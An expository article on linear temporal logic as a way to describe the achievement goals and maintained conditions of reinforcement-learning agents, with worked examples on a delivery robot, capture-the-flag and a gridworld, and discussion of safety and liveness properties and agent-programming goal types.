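# Linear temporal logic as a language for the goals and maintained conditions of learned agents

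## Runs, propositions and formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about how facts change over time. Ordinary propositional logic describes a single situation, such as the door being open and the light being off. LTL adds operators for order in time, so it can also express that the door will open at some point, that the light stays off throughout, or that the light stays off until the door opens. It is called "linear" because it treats time as a single line of moments without branches. Computer scientists began using it in the late 1970s to reason about programs. Researchers in robotics and machine learning now also use it to describe what a trained agent brings about and what it keeps true while doing so.

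### The agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state and, for each state s and action a, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. Because of these probabilities, the same moves can lead to different sequences of states. For example, in a capture-the-flag test case from *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas, 2023), a red agent next to a blue one in blue territory dies with probability 75%.

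The agent's policy gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. At every step the agent draws an action from those probabilities, the environment moves to a new state, and during training the agent receives a numerical reward. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of these rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

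Today the policy is usually a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable parameters. Yuasa and colleagues also train one to park a car. It takes in 19 numbers that describe the scene and outputs a probability distribution over actions, each made of two numbers. The parameters stay fixed after training and anyone can inspect them, but nobody can tell from them whether the car keeps clear of the wall, so a description in another language would be useful.

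A run, or trace, is the sequence of steps in one execution. Most training and testing happens in episodes, which are runs with an end. The parking episode ends when the car reaches its bay or hits a wall or the other vehicle; other tasks stop after a fixed number of steps. Because both the policy and the environment may involve chance, one policy generally produces many different runs. An LTL formula is true or false of each run individually.

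### From states to propositions

LTL formulas are built from propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a single step, rather than from quantities such as distances, speeds or joint angles. A labelling function L is therefore needed to turn raw states into propositions. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes L as a classifier that maps each state to the truth values of the chosen propositions. The label of a state is the set of propositions true in it. Applying L to each state of a run in order gives a sequence of labels, and the formula is true or false of that sequence.

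The most common kind of proposition uses a threshold. It is true when f(s) < c, where f is a function of the state s and c is a constant. For the parking car, Yuasa and colleagues use three such propositions: the distance to the goal is below 1, the distance to the other vehicle is below 3, and the distance to the wall is below 4. A car 0.9 from its goal and a car 0.1 from it are both "at goal", and a car at 1.1 is not. Three propositions allow 2³ = 8 labels, so the labelling reduces 19 continuous numbers to one of eight possibilities at each step. A person chooses the functions and thresholds before any formula exists, which limits what a formula can describe.

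Propositions don't have to be based on distance. For a later version of the capture-the-flag game, *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026) adds a proposition for whether the red agent has been defeated, which the game records as yes or no.

### Grammar and truth conditions

A formula is a proposition p, the constant "true", or anything that the following rules produce from shorter formulas φ and ψ:

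φ ::= p | true | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | φ ∨ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ are the familiar "not", "and" and "or". X stands for "at the next step" and U for "until". Let σ be the sequence of labels of a run, with σₜ the label at step t. Truth at step t then works as follows:

- p is true at t when p belongs to σₜ.
- ¬φ is true at t when φ is not true at t.
- φ ∧ ψ is true at t when both φ and ψ are true at t, and φ ∨ ψ when at least one of them is.
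- X φ is true at t when φ is true at t + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at t when there is a step k ≥ t at which ψ is true, and φ is true at every step j with t ≤ j < k.

A run satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0. The formula φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") is shorthand for ¬φ ∨ ψ, which is true whenever φ is false.

The two operators that matter most here, F ("eventually") and G ("always"), can be defined using U. F φ abbreviates true U φ. Since "true" holds at every step, the second half of the condition for U is always met, so F φ requires only that φ be true at some step k ≥ t. G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, which means there is no step from t onward at which φ fails, so φ is true at all of them.

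The present counts as part of the future, so F φ is true if φ is true now. The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to come true at some point, so it is not enough for φ to stay true forever. Once ψ has come true, φ can be true or false. A formula without a temporal operator concerns only the first step. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of the formula a, which is true of every run whose first state has the label a, whatever follows. Similarly, ¬hazard rules out a hazard only at the first step, and ruling it out at every step requires G ¬hazard.

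Operators can also be nested, and their order matters. Yang and colleagues express three standard control problems in LTL. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, getting an underpowered car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is F G up. F G up allows the pendulum to fall any number of times, as long as it eventually stops falling for good. The reverse order, G F up, is weaker on an endless run because it requires the pendulum only to keep coming back up, without ever having to stay there.

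A formula is easiest to evaluate backwards from the end of a run. F φ is true at a step if φ is true at that step or F φ is true at the next step. G φ is true if φ is true there and G φ is true at the next step. φ U ψ is true if ψ is true there, or if φ is true there and φ U ψ is true at the next step.

### From program verification to learned policies

Pnueli (1977) introduced the logic to computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, seeking a single method for proving programs correct. Earlier approaches had concentrated on programs that start, compute and stop, where correctness means that the output stands in the right relation to the input. That definition does not suit an operating system, which is meant to keep running. Pnueli reduced the notions of correctness then in use to two. Invariance means that a property holds throughout execution, for instance that two programs are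 never both in their critical sections (the stretches of code that must not run at the same time). Eventuality is a temporal dependence in which, whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner or later. His example is an operating system that answers every request, which in LTL is G(request → F grant). He adapted the notation from a tense logic in a book by Rescher and Urquhart, keeping F and G as "two basic tense operators". All his examples are programs, but the underlying model requires only that a system move in discrete steps, and Pnueli lists robot-driving programs among the systems it covers.

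Robotics researchers began using LTL to specify tasks, and reinforcement learning researchers followed. Yang and colleagues cite 2014 work by Fu and Topcu and by Sadigh and colleagues, and say the motive was that desirable behaviour is hard to encode in a reward function. Shao gives the example of a robot that has to patrol between points while avoiding obstacles, a task that is easy to write as a formula but awkward to write as a reward. More recently, *SpecRLBench* (2026) benchmarks how well agents trained on such specifications generalise. In all of this work, a person first writes the formula, and an algorithm then searches for a policy that satisfies it.

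In explanation, the policy comes first, and the researcher then looks for a formula that describes it. One reason to use temporal logic for this, given in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022), is that its formulas, unlike a reward function or a policy network, translate into short sentences of natural language.

### A delivery robot's run

Suppose a robot carries a parcel through a building, and its designers have chosen four propositions: *low* (the battery is low), *docked* (the robot is at its charging dock), *delivered* (the parcel is at its destination) and *hazard* (the robot is in a danger zone). One episode has six steps, numbered 0 to 5. Only *low* is true at steps 1 and 2, only *docked* at step 3, and only *delivered* at step 5. None of the propositions is true at steps 0 and 4. The table gives the truth value of each formula at each step.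 We treat the episode as complete at step 5, so F φ and G φ both reduce to φ there.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | none | low | low | docked | none | delivered |
| F delivered | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| G ¬hazard | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| F docked | true | true | true | true | false | false |
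| low → F docked | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| G(low → F docked) | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| (¬delivered) U docked | true | true | true | true | false | false |

The parcel arrives at step 5, so *F delivered* is true there. It is true at step 4 because it is true at step 5, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step. The formula is therefore true at step 0, which means the run satisfies it.

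No label contains *hazard*, so ¬hazard is true at all six steps and the run satisfies G ¬hazard. A single hazard at step 2 would make the formula false at steps 0, 1 and 2 but leave it true from step 3 on. The run would then not satisfy the formula, which has to be true at step 0.

To evaluate *G(low → F docked)*, we start with *F docked*, which is true up to step 3 and false afterwards because the robot does not return to the dock. The conditional *low → F docked* is true wherever the battery is not low, including steps 4 and 5, where *F docked* is false. The battery is low only at steps 1 and 2, and *F docked* is true at both. The conditional therefore holds at every step, so the run satisfies the whole formula. The pattern is the same as in Pnueli's requests and grants.

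The formula *(¬delivered) U docked* is true at step 0. The robot docks at step 3, which is the step k in the definition, and the parcel is not yet delivered at steps 0, 1 and 2. The delivery at step 5 does not affect this, since U places no condition on anything after k. At step 4 the formula is false, because the robot does not dock at that step or later.

Each of two small changes to the run makes one of the last two formulas false at step 0 and leaves the other three true. If the labels of steps 3 and 5 change places, the robot delivers the parcel at step 3 and docks only at step 5, so (¬delivered) U docked is false. If the order stays as it was but the battery runs low again at step 4, G(low → F docked) is false, because the episode ends with no further docking.

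### One task and one constraint

Joining the first two formulas gives F delivered ∧ G ¬hazard, which means that the robot delivers the parcel at some point and never enters a danger zone. This is the simplest case of the form F(task) ∧ G(constraint), in which the task is an achievement goal and the constraint is a maintained condition. *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a cart-pole problem of this kind, in which the cart must reach a region while staying within its limits and keeping the pole upright.

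Yuasa and colleagues explain trained policies with formulas of the same form. In their 2023 paper, the task and the constraint each combine propositions with "not", "and" and "or" in at most two clauses, with no further temporal operators. They trained one blue capture-the-flag player on the formula F(at red flag ∧ ¬red at blue flag) ∧ G(¬near red ∨ in blue territory). The player must reach the red flag when the red agent is not at the blue flag, and must never be near the red agent except in blue territory. In their 2026 paper, they explain that they use this form because it covers a general class of robot policies that complete a task while satisfying a set of constraints. In a navigation task with a moving chaser, their method most often finds the formula a person would write unprompted, which requires eventually being at the goal and always being clear of the chaser.

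Such a formula is short and easy to put into words, but it cannot express order. When task and constraint contain no temporal operators, the truth of F(task) ∧ G(constraint) depends only on which labels occur somewhere in the run, not on when or how often they occur. Both changes to the delivery run leave that set of labels unchanged, so no formula of this form over the four propositions can distinguish the original robot from one that delivers before it docks, or from one that finishes with a low battery and does not dock afterwards. Designers could add a proposition that records history, such as "has docked since the battery last ran low", but they would have to suspect beforehand that the distinction mattered. For a car that only has to park without a collision, the loss may matter little. An operator of the delivery robot, however, would want to know that it recharges before it delivers,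 and F delivered ∧ G ¬hazard leaves this out. When nobody knows in advance which parts of an agent's conduct depend on order, it is unclear how much of that conduct a formula of this form captures.

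## Goals the agent reaches at some point

A run satisfies the simplest achievement goal, F a, if a holds at some step, however late. Once a has held, nothing later can make the formula false. If the run is infinite, no finite number of steps without a can make it false either, because a may still occur. For example, a robot that has failed to deliver a parcel for a year has not yet violated F delivered.

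People who state a goal in English usually mean more than that the agent should reach it at some point. They expect the agent to get there and stay, to arrive in time, or to avoid something on the way. LTL has a different formula for each of these expectations.

### Stronger kinds of reaching

The table starts with F a and adds five stronger formulas. The runs in the last column are infinite, and a and b are both false wherever the column mentions neither.

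| Formula | Reading | A run that separates it from a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| F a | a holds at some point | a at step 0 only: violates G F a |
| G F a | a keeps coming back, without end | a at every even step: violates F G a |
| F G a | from some step on, a holds for good | a at every step, b never: violates F(a ∧ F b) |
| F(a ∧ F b) | a holds at some point, and b holds then or later | b at step 0, a at step 1, b at step 2: violates ¬b U a |
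| ¬b U a | a holds at some point, and b does not hold before that | a at step 3 only: violates a ∨ X(a ∨ X a) |
| a ∨ X(a ∨ X a) | a holds within two steps | b at step 0, a at step 1: violates ¬b U a |

Any run that satisfies one of the five stronger formulas also satisfies F a. Someone who knows only that a run satisfies F a therefore cannot tell whether the agent stayed, returned, hurried or kept clear of b.

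The formulas G F a and F G a matter most for agents that are meant to run indefinitely. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, train a simulated robot to move between coloured regions. They write "reach a green region and remain there" as F G green, and going back and forth between blue and green while avoiding yellow as G F green ∧ G F blue ∧ G ¬yellow. On a run with a last step, G F a and F G a are equivalent, since both are true exactly when a is true at that step.

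F(a ∧ F b) expresses order, but more loosely than its usual reading, "first a, then b". The delivery robot docks at step 3 and delivers at step 5, so its run satisfies F(docked ∧ F delivered), while a run that delivers first and docks last does not. A run that delivers, docks and delivers again also satisfies it, because the formula places no condition on what precedes the docking. Adding (¬delivered) U docked rules out any delivery before the first docking. F(a ∧ F b) is also true if a and b hold at the same step, whereas F(a ∧ X F b) requires b to hold at a strictly later step.

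In the formula ¬b U a, a is the condition that must be achieved. In *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011) describe a software assistant that must not book travel until someone approves the budget, which they write as (¬bookTravel) U budgetApproved. This formula requires the approval to come at some point, even if the assistant does not control the decision. It does not require the assistant ever to book the trip, and Dastani and colleagues expect programmers to pair it with a separate goal of booking travel.

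LTL can express deadlines, but the formulas are clumsy. Each additional step requires another nested X, so "delivered within five steps" takes five. The delivery run satisfies that formula but violates the version with four. If a robot records ten labels a second, a one-minute deadline takes 600 nested X's. Extensions of LTL that measure time replace these with a single operator, "within T time units".

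### Misreadings of F

The formula in brackets after F must be true at a single step. The delivery run satisfies F docked ∧ F delivered but violates F(docked ∧ delivered), because docked and delivered are never true at the same step. In general, F(a ∧ b) implies F a ∧ F b, but the reverse fails whenever a and b both occur but only at different steps. The English sentence "The robot eventually docks and delivers" could translate either formula.

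F(a ∨ b) is true exactly when F a ∨ F b is, so a run can satisfy it through either alternative alone. F(delivered ∨ ¬low), which is equivalent to F(low → delivered), can therefore be satisfied without a delivery, although it may look like a requirement to deliver even on a low battery. The run satisfies it at step 0, because the battery is not low then, and would do so even if the parcel never arrived. A run violates the formula only if the battery is low at every step and the parcel is never delivered. A designer who wants a delivery to follow whenever the battery runs low needs G(low → F delivered).

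F a is true of any run in which a holds at step 0, whatever the agent does afterwards. For example, if the parcel starts at its destination, F delivered is true even if the robot never moves. If a holds in all starting states, F a is true of every run and is therefore vacuous as a description of the agent. An algorithm that searches for formulas fitting a policy can easily return such a formula.

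A negated condition inside F has to hold only at the step that satisfies the goal. F(delivered ∧ ¬hazard) requires the robot to be out of the danger zone at the moment of delivery, but the robot may spend steps 1 to 4 inside the zone and still satisfy the formula. The formula (¬hazard) U (delivered ∧ ¬hazard) requires it to stay out up to and including the delivery. Likewise, the capture-the-flag task F(at red flag ∧ ¬red at blue flag) restricts the red agent's position only at the step when the blue player reaches the red flag.

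The formula F a does not specify how quickly the agent must reach a, which matters when designers turn formulas into training objectives. Jackermeier and Abate consider an objective called eventual discounting, which stays close to the probability of satisfying the formula. For F a, it gives the same return to every policy that eventually reaches a, however many steps that takes. They chose to discount every time step instead, and accepted that the trained policy might then satisfy the formula slightly less often. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a policy that always reaches a after 100 steps has a return of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, while one that has a 90% chance of reaching a after 10 steps, and otherwise never does, has a return of 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81. Discounting favours the fast policy, although the slow one satisfies F a more often. F does not account for effort either, so a robot that circles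 the building ten times before delivering satisfies F delivered as well as one that goes straight there.

F a also places no condition on what happens after a is achieved. Dastani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books meetings. A plain achievement goal is complete once the meeting is in everybody's diary, but diaries change, and the user wants the participants to remain available until the meeting takes place. Dastani and colleagues write this goal as F(scheduled ∧ (available U occurs)) and call the pattern "achieve then maintain".

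### Achievement goals in agent theory

Philosophers and computer scientists had a richer notion of an achievement goal long before anyone used LTL to explain neural policies. The standard account comes from Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, a logical theory of how an agent's beliefs, goals, actions and intentions fit together. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate its definitions, which build up in three stages:

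- LATER φ means ¬φ ∧ F φ: φ is false now and true at some later point.
- An agent has an achievement goal φ when it believes that φ is false now and has chosen LATER φ.
- The goal is persistent if, in addition, the agent does not give up that choice before it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

LATER a is the ordinary LTL formula ¬a ∧ F a, which avoids one of the problems above because it is false when a already holds at the start. Belief and choice, however, are not part of ordinary LTL. In this theory, an agent has chosen φ when φ is true in every course of events compatible with its choices. The F inside an achievement goal therefore applies to those courses of events, whereas F a by itself applies to the run that actually takes place. An agent can have a as a goal and never reach it, and a can come true without being any agent's goal.

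F a also doesn't specify when an agent should drop a goal. If one robot finds the door locked and gives up while another keeps trying forever, F delivered is false of both runs. If two robots succeed and one then keeps trying to deliver the same parcel, the formula is true of both. A designer could write the rule for dropping goals in temporal logic, but only if the labels include propositions such as "pursues a" and "believes a is impossible". Those propositions are available for agents whose programmers give them an explicit list of goals and beliefs, but a neural policy comes without one.

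Requiring that a goal be unachieved also causes a problem with repeated actions. Cohen and Levesque define intending an action as having a persistent goal of having done it. According to Creel and colleagues, Singh pointed out in 1992 that an agent then cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because after the first time it no longer believes that the action has not been done. Creel and colleagues answer that a lumberjack intends a deeper cut with each stroke, so the goals differ. The problem does not arise in LTL, which does not represent intentions. The formula F(chop ∧ X F chop) requires only two strokes at different steps.

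Singh also objects that Cohen and Levesque's theory can imply that a goal will come true even if the agent never acts, and this objection applies equally to F. The theory assumes that no agent persists with a goal forever, and that an agent may drop a goal only if it believes the goal achieved or impossible. So if the agent never comes to believe the goal impossible, and its beliefs about success are always correct, the goal must come true. This would hold even for an improbable wish and an agent that did nothing. Creel and colleagues block the result by assuming that agents do not put off acting forever. F delivered has no such condition, so it is true even if a cleaner finds the parcel and carries it to its destination.

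In their work on agent programming, Dastani and colleagues use an LTL formula to classify runs as satisfying a goal or not, and separate rules to determine what the agent does about the goal. When the goal is F φ and the agent already believes φ, it drops the goal. Otherwise it replaces the formula with an instruction to achieve φ. In the earlier framework they build on, the agent drops an achievement goal exactly when it knows φ to be true or impossible. The formula F φ is the same under both sets of rules, so the agent's commitment to the goal comes entirely from the rules. The guarantee that the agent's runs satisfy F φ also depends on the assumption that the instruction to achieve φ always leads the agent to believe φ eventually.

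### Achievement goals in engineering and planning

Engineers who write software requirements use "achieve" in a conditional sense. In the KAOS method ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), one of several surveyed in van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), an Achieve goal has the form G(P → F Q), like Pnueli's rule that the operating system answers every request. This is stronger than F Q in that it requires Q after every occurrence of P, but weaker in that it requires nothing if P never occurs.

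KAOS gives engineers standard ways to split such a goal into smaller ones. One way is to add a milestone R, which splits G(P → F Q) into G(P → F R) and G(R → F Q). Together, these guarantee the original goal. Splitting by cases requires more care. In van Lamsweerde's example, a train on one block of track must eventually reach the next. Two natural subgoals are that whenever the train is on its block, the signal ahead eventually turns to "go", and that whenever the train is on its block and the signal shows "go", the train eventually moves to the next block.

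These subgoals do not imply the original goal, because the signal may turn to "go" after the train has left. Van Lamsweerde's later overview, *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, describes how an automatic checker finds such a counterexample, in which the train goes back to the previous block. The missing subgoal is that the train stays on its block until it reaches the next one. Reading F docked ∧ F delivered as F(docked ∧ delivered) is the same mistake, since two things that each happen eventually need not happen at the same time.

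The later overview also changes the meaning of Achieve[P] to "P within T time units". It lists a target with no time limit among the reasons an agent may be unable to take responsibility for a goal. F with no deadline is too loose to be useful to engineers who have to assign each requirement to a component. Researchers explaining a trained policy usually leave out the deadline, so a formula they find can be true both of a car that parks promptly and of one that takes most of the episode to park.

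In AI planning, a goal was traditionally a set of desirable final states, and any plan that ended in one of them was correct. F a is slightly different because a only has to hold at some point. The delivery run satisfies F docked, but it fails as a plan for being docked because the robot is not at the dock at the end. Planning researchers later introduced temporally extended goals, which are sets of desirable sequences of states and can include deadlines, maintained conditions and several targets in order. All the formulas in the table above are goals of this kind. As in LTL, the goal is a property of the sequence and does not describe how an agent commits to it or gives it up.

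Planning research also produced a way to track a goal during a run. Jackermeier and Abate cite Bacchus and Kabanza for LTL progression, which replaces the formula at each step with what remains to be satisfied. For example, once the delivery robot has docked, F(docked ∧ F delivered) reduces to F delivered. The reinforcement learning system LTL2Action gives its policy network the updated formula at every step.

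### From formulas to things to reach and avoid

DeepLTL, Jackermeier and Abate's system, breaks a formula into a sequence of things to reach, each paired with things to avoid in the meantime. A single policy learns to follow such sequences and can then satisfy formulas absent from its training.

The system first translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one label per step and changes state based on it. The machine accepts an endless run if it visits certain accepting states infinitely often. For example, (¬delivered) U docked ∧ F delivered requires the delivery robot to dock, not to deliver before that, and to deliver eventually. Four states are enough for this formula, *start*, *recharged*, *done* and *failed*. From *start*, a label with *docked* alone leads to *recharged*, one with *delivered* alone leads to *failed*, and one with both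 leads to *done*. Any other label leaves the machine where it is. From *recharged*, *delivered* leads to *done*, the accepting state, where the machine then stays. On the original delivery run, the machine moves to *recharged* at step 3 and to *done* at step 5.

An algorithm then lists the paths from the current state to a loop through an accepting state. For each move along a path it collects two sets of labels. The reach set A⁺ contains the labels that take the machine to the next state on the path, and the avoid set A⁻ contains those that take it anywhere else, except back to the state it is in. The path from *start* through *recharged* to *done* gives two pairs:

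1. Reach a label with *docked* but not *delivered*, and avoid every label with *delivered*.
2. Reach a label with *delivered*, and avoid nothing.

Each pair works like an until-formula, "not A⁻ until A⁺", and the next pair takes over one step later.

Avoid sets defined this way can be too strict. A label with both *docked* and *delivered* would complete the task immediately, yet it belongs to the avoid set of the first pair because it leads off the chosen path. Jackermeier and Abate found that such restrictions can hamper the policy, so during execution DeepLTL avoids only labels that would lower expected performance by at least a preset threshold.

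Training does not require formulas. At the start of each episode, the system draws a random reach-avoid sequence. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for meeting a label it should avoid, and either event ends the episode. Training begins with single targets and moves on to longer sequences with labels to avoid. The agent also learns a value function, which estimates the policy's expected discounted reward from a given state with a given sequence left to complete.

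Given a new formula, the system builds the automaton, lists the sequences and follows the one with the highest estimated value. It chooses again each time the automaton changes state. This lets it plan around dangers. For (F green ∨ F yellow) ∧ G ¬blue, it can head for yellow when the way to green runs close to blue. It also takes later targets into account, whereas a system that treats each target separately may, for F(blue ∧ F green), pick a blue region far from green.

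Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with two earlier systems, LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL, on 16 complicated finite tasks in three simulated environments. DeepLTL's success rate ranged from 86% to 100%, compared with 7% to 100% for LTL2Action and 0% to 100% for GCRL-LTL. No finite episode can confirm that an agent satisfies a task of the form G F a ∧ G F b, so for these tasks Jackermeier and Abate counted how often the agent completed the cycle of targets. On one such task in a grid of letters, DeepLTL averaged 17.8 cycles per episode and GCRL-LTL averaged 6.7.

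The average number of steps to completion covers only successful runs, so it is hard to compare between systems with different success rates. On one task, LTL2Action averaged 32 steps and DeepLTL 44, but LTL2Action succeeded in only 7% of episodes and DeepLTL in 86%. The comparison is clearer on another task in the letter grid, where both GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL had a success rate of 100%. GCRL-LTL averaged 25.6 steps there and DeepLTL 9.5.

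## Conditions the agent keeps true throughout

The simplest maintained condition is G b. When b contains no temporal operator, computer scientists call G b an invariant. A single step without b makes G b false for good, just as a single step with a makes F a true for good. The word "maintain" is less strict in ordinary speech. A landlord who maintains a boiler has to repair it when it breaks, but doesn't have to prevent every breakdown.

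### Weaker forms of maintenance

Designers often want a rule that applies only in certain situations, applies only until some event, or allows lapses that are later repaired, and LTL has a formula for each. The rule that lasts until an event uses the weak until operator, written W. The formula φ W ψ is true if φ U ψ is true or if φ holds forever, so unlike U it does not require ψ to happen. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* takes weak until as basic and defines G φ as φ W false. Since "false" never comes true, φ has to hold at every step.

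The table applies four rules about the delivery robot's battery to three complete runs of six steps:

- Run A is the original run, with a low battery at steps 1 and 2 and the delivery at step 5.
- In run B, the robot delivers at step 3 and its battery is low at steps 4 and 5.
- In run C, the robot is in a danger zone with a low battery at step 1 only, and it delivers at step 5.

| Formula | Reading | Run A | Run B | Run C |
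|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬low | the battery is never low | false | false | false |
| G(hazard → ¬low) | the battery is never low in a danger zone | true | true | false |
| (¬low) W delivered | the battery is not low before the delivery | false | true | false |
| G(low → F ¬low) | a low battery always recovers | true | false | true |

G ¬low is strictly stronger than each of the other three formulas. The statement that the robot "keeps its battery charged" could mean any of the four.

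A conditional rule is satisfied vacuously if its condition never arises. Run A satisfies G(hazard → ¬low) only because the robot never enters a danger zone. Similarly, if the capture-the-flag constraint is written as G(near red → in blue territory), a blue player that never comes near the red agent satisfies it wherever it goes on the map.

The restoring rule G(¬b → F b) is equivalent to G F b, because F b is true whenever b is. The rule sets no limit on how long a lapse may last. An endless run in which the battery is low for 999 of every thousand steps satisfies it.

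Rules can also come into force repeatedly. The travel-booking assistant may have to stop booking whenever the budget runs out, until someone approves a new one. Dastani and colleagues write this as G(noMoney → ((¬bookTravel) U budgetApproved)). With W in place of U, the assistant could also comply by never booking again, even if no new budget is ever approved.

### Safety and liveness

A finite part of a run can show that G b is false, but it can never show that F a is false. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) use this difference to classify all properties of runs. They treat a property as a set of infinite runs, and make a finite run infinite by repeating its last state forever.

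- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that brings the run into P.

Informally, a safety property rules out some "bad thing", and a liveness property requires some "good thing". The bad thing must happen at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it, whereas the good thing can be spread over infinitely many steps, as in G F a.

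| Formula | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| F a | liveness | a can still occur after any beginning |
| G b | safety | the first step without b settles the matter |
| (¬b) W a | safety | b before a settles the matter |
| ¬b U a | neither | b before a refutes it, but so does waiting forever for a |
| G(¬b → F b) | liveness | b can still return after any lapse |
| a ∨ X(a ∨ X a) | safety | three steps without a settle the matter |

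The last row shows that a deadline changes the class of a goal, because "delivered at some point" is a liveness property and "delivered within five steps" is a safety property. The form of a formula can also show its class. *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic* proves that a formula expresses a safety property if its only temporal operators are X and W (also called "unless") and negation applies only to propositions. This result also covers G, because G φ is equivalent to φ W false.

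Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, even if it is neither one itself. Their proof separates the runs that fail at a definite point from those that fail only by never succeeding.

A finite beginning is hopeless if no continuation brings it into P. Let S be the set of runs with no hopeless beginning. S is a safety property because any run outside it has a hopeless beginning, and every run that shares that beginning is also outside S. S contains all of P, and may also contain runs that fail P without ever becoming hopeless. Let L be the set of all runs except those. The runs in both S and L are then exactly the runs in P.

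L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning is not hopeless, some continuation is in P, and therefore in L. If it is hopeless, every continuation lies outside S, and L contains everything outside S. Alpern and Schneider give the proof in topological terms, where safety properties are the closed sets, liveness properties are the dense sets and S is the closure of P.

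For ¬b U a, a beginning is hopeless if b occurs in it before a has occurred, so S is (¬b) W a. L excludes only the runs that fail without becoming hopeless, which are those where neither a nor b ever occurs, so L is F a ∨ F b. Most people would instead split the formula into (¬b) W a and F a. This also works, because the theorem guarantees that a split exists but not that it is unique. In F(task) ∧ G(constraint), the two parts are already written separately.

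Alpern and Schneider also prove that, as long as there are at least two states, every property is the conjunction of two liveness properties, so the theorem does not by itself show that safety and liveness are the natural parts of a property. They use the division because the two classes need different proofs. To prove a safety property, one shows that something holds at the start and that every step preserves it. To prove a liveness property, one typically finds a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

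The definitions also do not depend on what a particular environment allows. F delivered is a liveness property even if the parcel has just fallen into a river, because the states so far can still be followed, in some sequence, by one in which the parcel is delivered. In practice the robot has failed, but the formula alone does not show this.

A safety property on its own does not require an agent to do anything. Lamport notes in *Liveness* that an algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section trivially satisfies mutual exclusion, the standard example of an invariant. Similarly, a delivery robot that never leaves its dock satisfies G ¬hazard.

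### Protected, guaranteed and incidental invariants

"Maintained" suggests that the agent does something to keep the condition true. G b does not require this. It can hold because the agent protects b, because nothing in the environment could make b false, or because the agent's route happens never to affect b. All three can occur in one small gridworld:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
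|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | free | free | free | free | free | rock |
| Bottom row | start | pit | goal | mat | free | vault |

The agent moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. A wall separates the vault from column 5, so nothing can enter the vault. The agent loses one point for each move and ten more for entering the pit, but there is no extra penalty for stepping on the mat. The episode ends at the goal. The best policy from the start is to move up, right twice and down, which takes four moves, compared with two through the pit.

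The resulting run satisfies G ¬pit, G ¬mat and G ¬vault. The formulas differ only in the name of the cell. If the designers had painted all three cells red and used the single proposition *red*, G ¬red would cover them all. But the agent makes a detour to avoid the pit, has no reason to visit the mat and cannot enter the vault.

Comparing the agent with a random policy shows which invariant is guaranteed. Suppose the random policy chooses each direction with probability 1/4, and moving into a wall has no effect. Before reaching the goal, this policy enters the pit in 134/149 of episodes (about 90%) and steps on the mat in 20/149 (about 13%). It never enters the vault. G ¬vault therefore holds under any policy and is vacuous as a description of the agent.

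Comparing the trained agent with the random policy does not distinguish the pit from the mat, since the trained agent avoids both more often. To tell them apart, an experimenter can push the agent towards a violation and see whether it corrects its course. From the cell in column 5, the mat lies on the straight line to the goal, just as the pit does from the start. An agent placed in that cell walks straight over the mat, because going round would take two extra moves, but from the start it makes two extra moves to avoid the pit. The test therefore rules out G ¬mat as a condition the agent maintains, but not G ¬pit.

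A failed correction is weaker evidence when the policy is a neural network. A push can put the network in a state that was absent from its training, where it may make a mistake it reliably avoids elsewhere. Pushes that leave the agent in familiar states are more informative. A successful correction shows that the agent's behaviour depends on the threat to b, but it doesn't show that the agent aims to keep b true.

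An invariant can also hold by chance. The route round the pit passes directly above it, so if moves sometimes slipped downwards, some runs would satisfy G ¬pit only because the agent did not slip there. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) distinguishes plans that keep a condition q true whatever the outcomes of uncertain actions from plans that do so only if the outcomes are favourable. A single run that satisfies G q could come from either kind of plan.

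### Maintenance goals in agent programming

Research on programming agents with explicit goals distinguishes between reactive and proactive maintenance of a condition. Dastani and colleagues take this distinction from *On proactivity and maintenance goals* by Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006). An agent with a reactive goal restores the condition after it has failed, while an agent with a proactive goal anticipates the failure and avoids it. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) gives the example of a Mars robot that has to keep its fuel above a threshold. With a reactive goal, the robot refuels once the level has dropped too low, and with a proactive goal it acts before that happens.

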